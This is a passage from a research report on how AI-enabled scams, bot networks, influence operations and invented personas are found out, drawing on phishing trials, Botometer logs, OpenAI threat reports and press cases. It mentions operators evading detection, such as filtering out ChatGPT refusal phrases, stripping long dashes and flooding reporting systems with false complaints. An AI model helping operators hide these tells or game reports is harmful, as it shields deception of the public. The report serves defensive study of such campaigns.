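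The trial differs from a real scam in two ways that have opposite effects. A university had introduced the partners, so participants had less reason for suspicion than someone texted by a stranger. But they had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target with doubts can stop replying. Going silent protects the target but produces no report, and the operator moves on to somebody else.

### A button for reporting suspicious email

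MacGregor told no one about his suspicion, while the people in the chat study told the operator about theirs. At the company where Lain and colleagues ran their phishing trial, employees could report a suspicious email to the IT department with one click. The trial ran from July 2019 to October 2020, before language models could write a convincing email on request, so it is evidence about how well pooled reports work but not about how well people spot AI.

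About 10% of the reports on the simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees received these emails at random times, so Lain and colleagues could not measure how quickly employees would report a real mass mailing. They estimated that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that somebody would very probably do so within five minutes.

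The table shows this calculation for groups of different sizes. The lower figure in each range uses a 7.6% reporting rate, as in the least active group of employees, and the higher figure uses 22%, as in the most active. Both figures assume that people decide independently whether to report the email.

| Employees who receive the email | At least one report within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | At any time |
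|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2% | 2–9% | 8–22% |
| 10 | 7–20% | 21–60% | 55–92% |
| 100 | 53–89% | 90% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

"Very probably" slightly overstates the chance that someone will report a mailing to 100 people within five minutes, but half an hour is enough. Half an hour often isn't enough for an email to ten people, and an email to one person usually goes unreported.

Lain and colleagues give the average accuracy of the reports as 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. This average seems to include reports of the company's own simulated emails, which would raise it because they were all fake. Of the other messages that employees reported, only 18% were neither harmless nor spam. That figure is more useful for planning a reporting desk, which normally receives no simulated emails.

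The low hit rate did little harm, because the automatic filter left the IT department only about one and a half emails a day to check. Staff overturned the filter's classification only 50 times in 15 months. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout, although 90% of those who reported anything sent in six messages or fewer.

Employees who got feedback after correctly reporting a malicious email went on to report more than those who got no feedback. This may overstate the benefit of feedback, because everyone who got it had already correctly reported a malicious email, while some of the others had only reported legitimate mail. Of the people who fell for an email, 6% reported it immediately afterwards.

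The best evidence that pooling works comes from real attacks. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. Lain and colleagues searched the company's incoming mail for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, or about 31 for every report. They did this matching for the study, so these are emails the company could have stopped rather than emails it did stop.

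The search relied on similarities between emails in the same campaign, so it would work less well if an operator had a language model write each email from scratch.

### What a bot check records

Looking up an account in a bot-checking tool, unlike reporting it, doesn't ask anyone to act, so lookups may capture suspicions that people would never report. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied the logs of Botometer, a free service from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 by how automated they looked.

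The logs run from September 2020 to June 2023 and contain about 251 million queries, nearly all of them from researchers and programs working through long lists. Elmas removed every requester who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day or queried faster than a person could read the results. That left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts, counting each requester once per account per day. If these checks reflect suspicion, most of it was solitary, since 85.3% of the accounts were checked only once in almost three years.

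A check suggests suspicion but doesn't prove it, because Botometer did not ask people why they were checking. They may have suspected the account, been curious, or wanted to use the result in an argument. On 5 August 2022, 217 requesters checked Elon Musk, who was then in a public dispute with Twitter over how many of its users were bots. Probably few of them thought Musk was a bot. Some people also checked themselves. Among users who told Botometer that an account was human and gave a reason, most said that the account was theirs or that they knew the owner. But self-checks can't explain most of the log, since it contains six times as many accounts as requesters.

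The logs also miss the suspicions of people who had never heard of Botometer or were already sure. Accounts posting in English are overrepresented. Among the checked accounts that Elmas could match to a sample of public tweets, 62% posted mainly in English, compared with 34% of the sample. The typical checked account was nearly four years old, about twice the age of the typical account in the sample, and only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger. Users of the tool mostly checked established accounts that posted opinions, especially about politics and cryptocurrency. They would rarely have checked an account like the two-day-old one that wrote to Ruth.

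Botometer didn't give most of these accounts bot-like scores either. The median was 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more, the conventional threshold.

The platform was more likely to suspend accounts that several people had checked at once. Elmas counted a case of collective suspicion whenever at least five requesters checked the same account on the same day, which happened 1,859 times and involved 801 accounts. Their median bot score was 0.63, and 28.3% were in the bot-like range. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The gap remained after Elmas adjusted for bot score, followers, number of posts, political content and date.

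Suspension is a useful test because it doesn't depend on Botometer's score. But platforms suspend accounts for harassment and spam as well as automation, and the people who checked an account may also have reported it. The suspensions suggest that collectively suspected accounts more often broke some rule, but don't show whether they were bots.

### When suspicions add up

Checks by five people in one day were only modest evidence that an account would get a bot-like score. The odds of such a score were about 1 to 5 among all checked accounts and about 2 to 5 among those that five people had checked in a single day at least once. In the experiment with bots on a purpose-built social network, each additional report nearly doubled the odds. If the Botometer checks had been as informative and as independent as those reports, four more people checking an account should have raised the odds about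 sixteenfold.

Part of the shortfall must come from the score, a rough measure that blurs any difference between the groups. The checks were also clearly not independent. In October 2022, Musk put a peace plan for Ukraine to a Twitter poll, and when users voted it down, he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, groups of people checked Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of a Ukrainian presidential adviser. If five people check an account because they have all seen the same accusation, a reporting desk learns little more from their checks than from the accusation itself.

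A cluster of checks in January 2023 looks more promising. Over four days, groups of 5 to 15 requesters checked 212 accounts, most of them with the names and long strings of digits that Twitter generates automatically. The requesters probably influenced one another too, but they seem to have been following a pattern across accounts. Such a pattern is a different kind of evidence from a crowd's opinion of one account, and someone with access to the platform's records can test it.

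The content of people's reports can therefore be more useful to a desk than the number of reports. Some of Botometer's users explained why they thought an account was a bot, or a "cyborg" run partly by a person. Of the explanations for cyborgs, 27% mentioned coordination with other accounts. A few people who had called an account a bot described scripted private messages, which a tool that reads only public posts cannot see. A desk that records these reasons can distinguish five people repeating a rumour from two who noticed different things.

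The usefulness of pooling reports also depends on how the desk groups them. If users had reported one in every 100 of the Zurich comments, there would have been about 18 reports in four months, scattered through the queue of a forum with thousands of new comments a day. A moderator who judged each comment separately would have seen a fluent, relevant argument and probably dismissed the report. If the reports had been grouped by account, many would still have been the only one for their account, but two or three about the same account would have given the moderator a reason to read its history and look for contradictory life stories. Reddit's staff could also have compared that account with the 21 accounts that their filters had already hidden.

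## Threat reports: where the first lead on organised campaigns came from

Reddit's filters hid 21 of the Zurich accounts, but the company did not realise that one team was running them all. Finding such links is the job of threat investigators at platforms and model providers. Their employers publish some of the results as threat reports. These describe an operation, often in detail, and what the company did to stop it, but they seldom identify who noticed it first.

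### What each investigator can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is one of the few threat reports that name the source of the first lead. It describes a network that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time, probably from in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the apps the scammers used to message their targets.

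OpenAI could read the messages that the scammers asked ChatGPT to write or translate, and could see the forged passports and fake trading screens they made with it. OpenAI also found records of workers' debts and fines, and talk of detention and escape, which suggest that some of the scammers were themselves trafficking victims. But it could not see what the targets paid. The estimate that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets and the reported losses of thousands of dollars both come from the scammers' own messages.

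OpenAI doesn't say what made WhatsApp suspicious. WhatsApp's software may have detected accounts messaging too many strangers, or a target may have reported them. If it was a target, the person who first found the campaign was two steps removed from OpenAI and isn't mentioned in its account of the case.

A model provider sees the operator's side of the work, including drafts, a manager's instructions, the language of the prompts and when they arrive. It often can't see what happens next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably based in China, who drafted flattering emails offering American officials and analysts paid consulting work. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone had sent or answered the emails.

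A provider also sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian operation, "Stop News", that used ChatGPT to write scene descriptions for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which generator it was. If an operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own computers, no provider sees the prompts.

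Platforms see when an account was created, where its users log in, whom they contact and how many people respond. Some of this is public. Facebook, for example, shows which countries a Page is managed from, and one supposed Argentinian news outlet in OpenAI's February 2026 report had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

Outside researchers usually have only public material, but they can check it against other public sources. OpenAI's investigators do this too. They looked into "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on 53 articles and who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. They found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

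OpenAI made similar checks on the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), 34 of the 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some of the experts listed by the institute say it falsely claimed them. These academics had better evidence than any investigator because each knew whether they had joined, so they only needed to come across the website to recognise a false listing.

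### How leads pass between them

Companies sometimes pass leads to each other privately. Meta gave OpenAI its first lead on "No Bell", an operation that planted pro-Russian articles in African news outlets. Meta banned the operation's Facebook Pages, and OpenAI banned the account used to write for them. OpenAI also passes leads to other companies. According to the June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI detected somebody using ChatGPT to build malware, then worked with the company hosting the code to remove it.

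Published reports can also provide leads. In October 2025, OpenAI said that an Anthropic report exposing an operation had enabled it to link that operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Outsiders have also corrected OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI had rated Stop News as fairly successful, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. It lowered the rating after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the websites without the administrators knowing.

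When a provider bans an operator, the operator's accounts on other platforms may stay active. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of a China-linked network on X that was still running after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another case, in which X appears to have suspended a group of accounts without OpenAI's help. Several people may therefore find parts of the same network without knowing about each other, which can make it unclear who found it first.

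### Who gets credit for the first lead

The table covers 28 cases in six OpenAI reports from June 2025 to August 2026. Each case study counts once, even if it describes several networks. A case has a stated first finder only if OpenAI says what started the investigation or how it detected the activity. Phrases like "we identified and banned" don't count, because OpenAI could also write them after a tip. An outside report that overlaps with the case doesn't count either, unless OpenAI says the report prompted the investigation.

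| Report | Cases | Own monitoring | Another company | Researcher | Journalist | Target | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
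| Total | 28 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

OpenAI does not state who first found the activity in 24 of the 28 cases (86%), including every case in three of the six reports. In the other four cases, three leads came from Meta or WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and one came from OpenAI's own monitoring. That one was malware the operator had disguised as a tool for video gamers. Without the five hacking cases and one surveillance case, 22 cases of scams, influence operations and other impersonation remain, and OpenAI states who first found the activity in three of them.

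Two of the 24 cases are borderline. OpenAI says that it "detected" the accounts behind "Sneer Review", a Chinese influence operation, which may mean that its own systems flagged them. In "Wrong Number", a Cambodian job scam, the operators texted a seemingly random set of British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI calls the message to the investigator the initial text but doesn't say that it started the investigation. Even if both cases were counted, the first lead would still be unstated in the other 22. The investigator was also a very unusual target, because they could look for the text in the company's own records, while Ruth would have had to find somebody to send it to.

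The reports don't establish whether OpenAI mostly learns about operations from other companies. Other companies supplied the first lead in three of the four cases where the source is stated, but the total including unstated cases could be anywhere from 3 to 27. Many of the unstated cases probably began with OpenAI's own monitoring. It has good reason to thank partners publicly but keep quiet about its own detection methods, because operators can read the reports too. The unstated cases also mean that the zeros for researchers, journalists and targets don't show that these people found nothing.

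The table also covers only one company. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta publish threat reports too, and may be more or less open about where their first leads came from. Any of them could say whether a case began with a user report, a partner's tip or its own monitoring without revealing much that would help an operator.

### Found from outside: the fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) explain how they discovered the fox8 botnet as outsiders. Their lead was "as an AI language model", a stock phrase ChatGPT used to include when it refused requests. A bot that posts whatever the model returns will sometimes post the refusal, so they searched Twitter for the phrase.

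Most of the results came from people quoting ChatGPT, so the researchers had to look at the accounts that posted them. Some of the accounts seemed automated and promoted the same few websites. The researchers named the botnet after one of these sites, fox8.news. They used such shared features to identify 1,140 accounts and checked their work by hand. The accounts used stolen photographs and replied to and retweeted one another.

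Software for recognising AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones. The researchers used the refusals to work out where to look, then identified the accounts by their coordination. They published their findings but did not establish who ran the botnet.

Menczer told *Wired* that they had noticed the botnet only because its operators were sloppy. One line of code to discard any post containing the phrase would have hidden the botnet from their search. Operators learn to remove such signs. After people began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing, several of the operators that OpenAI banned told ChatGPT not to use them. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence. The garbling is also a clue, but it is harder to search for.

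### Found from inside: "cyber special operations"

The next case began with ChatGPT conversations, which no search of public posts could have found. In mid-October 2025, a user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from supposed foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

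The status report mentioned a hashtag that the campaign had launched, meaning roughly "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found a small number of uses, starting in late October, on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Because the phrase is so rare and the timing and content matched, this is strong evidence that the campaign was real and that the user had inside knowledge of it.

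The investigators then looked for links to earlier operations. One X account that used the hashtag had no earlier activity except insulting a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group in January. The user had also described a website exposing dissidents' personal details as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words were the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China influence operation. Meta had attributed Spamouflage in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI banned the user's account, linked it to somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement, and published the case in February 2026.

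OpenAI does not say how the account first came to its attention. The refused request may have triggered a review, but that is a guess. Others had noticed some of what the user described before OpenAI did. According to the user, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Another prompt described spreading false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such posts in October 2023, more than two years before OpenAI published evidence of who was probably behind them.

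The prompts also describe how the operators abused reporting systems. They claimed to have provoked a dissident into arguing with them on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that they sent the reports, but X had restricted his account by late November. Some of the false reports against other dissidents apparently included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. If a reporting desk acts on the number of complaints, attackers could easily use it against the people it is meant to protect.

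### Are the campaigns crude, or only the known ones?

fox8 and the campaign against Takaichi both look rather amateurish. The botnet posted its own refusals, and the campaign's videos had at most four views each when OpenAI checked in November. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, find the same pattern in nine case studies for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. They conclude that AI has let influence operations produce more content, faster, but that most of it is poor and reaches few real people.

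The flaws they describe are sometimes comical. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, published articles with the AI prompts still in them. Falsos Amigos, a network that disguised articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. Its website code also contained part of the prompt for a "vibrant and sleek" AI-generated logo.

But these flaws also make an operation easier to find. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call their cases a representative sample of documented operations, so the sample can't show what undocumented ones are like. They note that researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted in 2023 that language models would make influence operations more persuasive and harder to discover. If they were right, the sample would be missing some of the best operations.

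A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter:

odds that a known campaign is crude = odds that any campaign is crude × (chance of catching a crude one ÷ chance of catching a polished one)

Suppose nine out of ten known campaigns are crude. The share of all campaigns that are crude then depends on how much easier crude ones are to catch.

| Crude campaigns are | Share of all campaigns that are crude |
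|---|---|
| as easy to catch as polished ones | 90% |
| 3 times as easy | 75% |
| 10 times as easy | 47% |
| 30 times as easy | 23% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but operations that investigators could find without relying on flaws in the posts can help answer the question. A model provider can recognise an operation from its prompts, however good the resulting posts are, so its cases should be less biased towards crude operations. They may still be biased towards careless operators. For example, one user in a Cambodian scam network gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

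OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 for activity that stays on one platform with little response to 6 for the greatest impact. Its reports from June 2025 to August 2026 contain 13 ratings. Eight are in the two lowest categories, three in category 3 and two at the low end of category 4. Even among cases that a provider reported, most operations reached few people, which supports Sadek and Fulde-Hardy.

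Low reach doesn't prove that the content was bad. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Tweets from the same prompt were presumably about equally good, so the difference in views came mostly from the audience each account already had.

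Public view counts can be hard to interpret too. Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still conclude that it failed to engage real people, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. They may be right, but many people watch videos without commenting.

A simpler reason to think that many operations really are crude is that the people running them often have to satisfy a boss or client who counts posts. An operator whose pay depends on the number of posts has little reason to try to get more shares or comments. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign in support of an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, the instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the contractor to send daily progress updates. The user behind the Takaichi plan recorded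 over 50,000 posts by their unit on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had more than 300 shares or comments.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a more polished operation, "Dark Clark", a Russian effort behind a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who did research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their original work, so software that looks for AI-written text would have been useless against it.

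The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports showed OpenAI work that the operators had largely done without AI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated Dark Clark in category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

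An Iranian operation exposed at the same time used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The editors who accepted them were targets, and evidently many were fooled. NPR reports that among the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

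Most AI-enabled influence operations are probably crude, because content is cheap to produce in bulk and clients pay for volume. But the few that do the most damage are also likely to be missing from the record. OpenAI would have had nothing to find in an operation like Dark Clark if its staff had written their own reports or run a model on their own computers. Leaked contractor documents suggest that some companies are trying to build more sophisticated systems, though Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of one in use.

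### What outsiders can still examine

Outsiders are the main check on what companies choose to publish, and they have lost much of their access to platform data since fox8. When Yang and Menczer searched, academics could still get large amounts of Twitter data free. The company began charging in 2023, which is also why Botometer's logs end that June. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to follow posts across Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and is closed to most newsrooms.

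Some of the organisations that investigated these campaigns have also shrunk or closed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind the 2023 prediction, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December, and the FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.

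The FBI's departure matters because the bureau could pass on leads that no company had. In 2020, a tip from the FBI led Facebook to Peace Data, a fake news site run by people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Like Dark Clark, it had recruited real people who didn't know whom they were working for. Nobody can say how many operations have gone unnoticed since these teams closed. Commercial firms, European agencies and newsrooms still find operations, but the firms tend to write about threats to the kind of customer who pays them.

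The European Union has restored part of this access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers use publicly available data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

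The two routes suit different stages of an investigation. Researchers who want non-public data must explain in advance what they need and why, which is easier when they are studying a known network than when they are looking for an unknown one. Yang and Menczer searched for a phrase without knowing what it would turn up, and the public-data route would suit that kind of search better. The research must also concern risks within the EU, so work on a campaign aimed at Argentina and Bolivia might not qualify. The law was written with platforms and search engines in mind, so it is much better suited to obtaining posts and account records than to obtaining prompts like those that exposed the plan against Takaichi.

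## Case reports: how invented and impersonated people were found out

People with no access to prompts or login records have exposed a number of AI-made fakes. They include editors reading pitches from strangers and employees on calls with someone who looked like the finance director. The published accounts usually name the person who first had doubts and explain why, which OpenAI's reports seldom do.

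### People who never existed

In March 2019, a LinkedIn user called Katie Jones began inviting people who worked on Russia to connect with her. She claimed to be a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fifty-two people accepted, including a senior State Department official and an economist whom the White House was considering for the Federal Reserve.

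An unrelated spying operation had recently made Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, wary. He became suspicious of Jones because he thought he "ought to have heard of her" if she had really worked on Russia for years, Satter reported in *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets* (2019) for the Associated Press (AP). CSIS told the AP that it employed nobody of that name, and the University of Michigan could find no record of her degrees. Experts then pointed to flaws around her eyes and hair that are typical of computer-generated faces.

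Giles had trouble finding anyone who would act. *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019) recounts that CSIS, when told about the profile, replied that its first guess was "a Russian troll" and did nothing more. Giles and his co-authors expected no help from LinkedIn either, and it was unclear which government agency would be responsible, so a journalist was the best option. The account disappeared soon after the AP asked LinkedIn about it. Nobody established who ran it, and the operator may already have finished with it, because Jones seems to have stopped sending invitations before anyone suspected her.

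Jones invited at least 53 people, and in the published accounts only Giles reported her. If nobody else did, at most about 2% of the people she invited noticed and reported the fake, compared with 8% to 22% in the company phishing trial. Some people had doubts but ignored them. Lionel Fatton, who teaches in Geneva, remembered hesitating and then thinking, "What's the harm?"

"Oliver Taylor", supposedly a student at the University of Birmingham, wrote opinion pieces for Jewish and Israeli news outlets. In April 2020 he accused Mazen Masri, a London academic, and his wife, the campaigner Ryvka Barnard, of being "known terrorist sympathizers". They deny this, and couldn't see why a student would single them out. Masri looked up Taylor's photograph, thought something about the face "seemed off", and contacted a news agency. According to Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows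 new disinformation frontier* (2020), the university had no record of Taylor, the phone number he had given editors led to an error message, and six experts saw signs that the photograph was generated.

Masri was strictly a bystander, since the article was meant to deceive its readers, but he had an unusually strong motive to investigate. The editors had less reason to look into Taylor. They had accepted his pitches by email without much checking, and he hadn't asked for money. War on Want, the charity where Barnard worked, dates the first attack to 7 April, and Reuters published its story about three months later. Two outlets deleted Taylor's work after Reuters began asking questions, but the *Jerusalem Post* kept his articles online.

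### Editors who caught a fake and kept quiet

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard. Tobitt found for the trade publication Press Gazette that many of the people Blanchard quoted do not seem to exist (*Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, 2025).

*Wired* was apparently the first to catch her. In May it published her feature about couples who held weddings in video games. Afterwards she couldn't provide the details its payment system required, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human, according to Tobitt's follow-up, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. *Wired* concluded that the story was invented only after looking more closely at the details. It replaced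 the article with a note saying that it didn't meet editorial standards, and the note gave other editors little reason to suspect the author.

In early August, Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, who edits Dispatch, a publication for long reported features. The story was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, and he could find no trace of the town. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself". When he asked to see her public-records requests, she ignored the question, and he alerted Press Gazette. Press Gazette's story appeared on 21 August and led Business Insider to review its other first-person essays. Business Insider removed 38 essays in all.

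At least two more editors then came forward to say they had seen through Blanchard. One had described a made-up source to show her what the magazine wanted, and she promised to interview that person. The other noticed that she had pasted her name onto other people's academic papers. Of these four editors, only Furedi seems to have warned anyone outside his own publication.

The *Mississippi Free Press* had a similar experience in April 2026, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). Its opinion editor grew suspicious of a columnist when the name on an invoice didn't match, but the column had already been published. He soon found another editor who had caught the same writer earlier.

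### "Daniel Robson" and borrowed trust

The writer "Daniel Robson" placed more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets before he was exposed in September 2026. He had pitched Türkiye Today, a Turkish news site, an investigation into an alleged Canadian drug and smuggling network. Its managing editor, Ilker Sezer, checked the evidence and found it unreliable, and Robson refused to speak on a video call. Sezer also noticed that Robson's photograph was probably AI-generated, and that his articles defended the Moroccan state and attacked its critics.

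Türkiye Today then asked Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for Robson. Perreaux had accepted an article from Robson the year before, but realised he couldn't vouch for him. In The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026), he recalls that his heart sank when he heard about the video call. On 24 September, Policy Options (2026) announced that it had removed the article because it could not resolve its concerns about the contributor's identity. Türkiye Today published *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) five days later. Sezer was therefore the first finder, although Perreaux was the first to warn Canadian readers.

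The *Ottawa Citizen*, which had published Robson three times, asked to meet him. He said he was in France and could communicate only by email because of dental surgery. When the editors insisted, he said he was incensed and stopped replying. His articles suggest a motive, but nobody has publicly identified the operator.

Perreaux trusted Robson because other Canadian publications had already run his work, and calls this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential." Blanchard used links to her earlier articles as credentials too, and Jones's connections made her look credible to the next person she invited. Each person who accepted one of these fakes probably made the next person less likely to question it.

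Several Canadian outlets removed Robson's work within days of Türkiye Today's inquiries. They didn't need new evidence about his writing, because each discovered that it had never verified who he was.

### Real people, imitated

An imitation of a real person should be easier to check than an invented one, because the real person can deny it if someone asks. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, got a message, apparently from the finance chief in London, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, all of them fake. CNN reported at the time that the employee paid out about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Checking before paying would have prevented the loss, but the video call seemed to make that unnecessary.

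In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number about a confidential acquisition, followed by a call in a voice that sounded like that of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Bloomberg, the executive noticed that the voice was slightly mechanical and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Two months later, US Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from somebody who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him for his views on firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. Senate security staff warned other offices, and the press obtained the warning.

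On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got the same recorded call, in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls appeared to come from a number linked to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and recipients contacted her. By the next day, the state's attorney general was investigating and the White House had said the recording was fake.

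It took about a month to find out who made the recording. Investigators traced the calls to a company in Texas, and then Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer admitted commissioning it. Recipients could tell that something was wrong, but identifying who was responsible required records and a participant's account.

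Impersonation of a real person can go undetected if nobody contacts that person. In 2026, *Science* published an article by someone impersonating the British journalist Caroline Williams. It had communicated with the impostor only by email and discovered the fraud three months later, when staff saw the real Williams warning editors about an impostor.

| Case | Who first doubted, and why | What settled it | How long the fake lasted | Who made it public |
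|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Jones | Giles, a target, had never heard of her | Employer and university had no record of her | About a month, and three until publication | AP |
| Oliver Taylor | Masri, whom he attacked, found the attack and the photograph odd | University had no record of him | Nearly seven months | Reuters |
| Margaux Blanchard | *Wired*, over payment, and later Furedi, over an invented town | Sources and places that nobody could trace | Four months, though *Wired* knew much sooner | Press Gazette |
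| Daniel Robson | Sezer, a target, distrusted the pitch | Refused calls, weak evidence, and nobody who could vouch for him | More than eight months | Policy Options, then Türkiye Today |
| Arup | The employee, over a secret transaction | Head office | About a week | Hong Kong police |
| Ferrari | The executive, over an unfamiliar number and voice | A personal question | One call | Bloomberg |
| Senator Cardin | Cardin, over questions that were out of character | State Department | One call | Senate staff, then the press |
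| Biden robocall | Recipients, over a request not to vote | White House | About a day | State attorney general; NBC News found the maker |

In five of the eight cases, a person or institution with independent knowledge confirmed that the identity was false. In the Robson case, the person Türkiye Today asked could not confirm anything, which was also informative. Detection software did not settle any of the eight cases, and in Blanchard's case it pointed to the wrong conclusion.

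### Which clues better AI removes

Flaws in the media are the clue that disappears fastest. The experts who examined Jones's and Taylor's photographs looked for glitches that image generators no longer produce. Furedi recognised ChatGPT's style in a pitch, but people already struggle to identify newer models' writing in laboratory tests. Local knowledge may help people spot fakes for a little longer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that the AI presenters and American voice actors in a network of videos about Alberta's secession movement often mispronounced words and got the province's politics wrong. A better model would make fewer mistakes about Alberta and pronounce its place names correctly.

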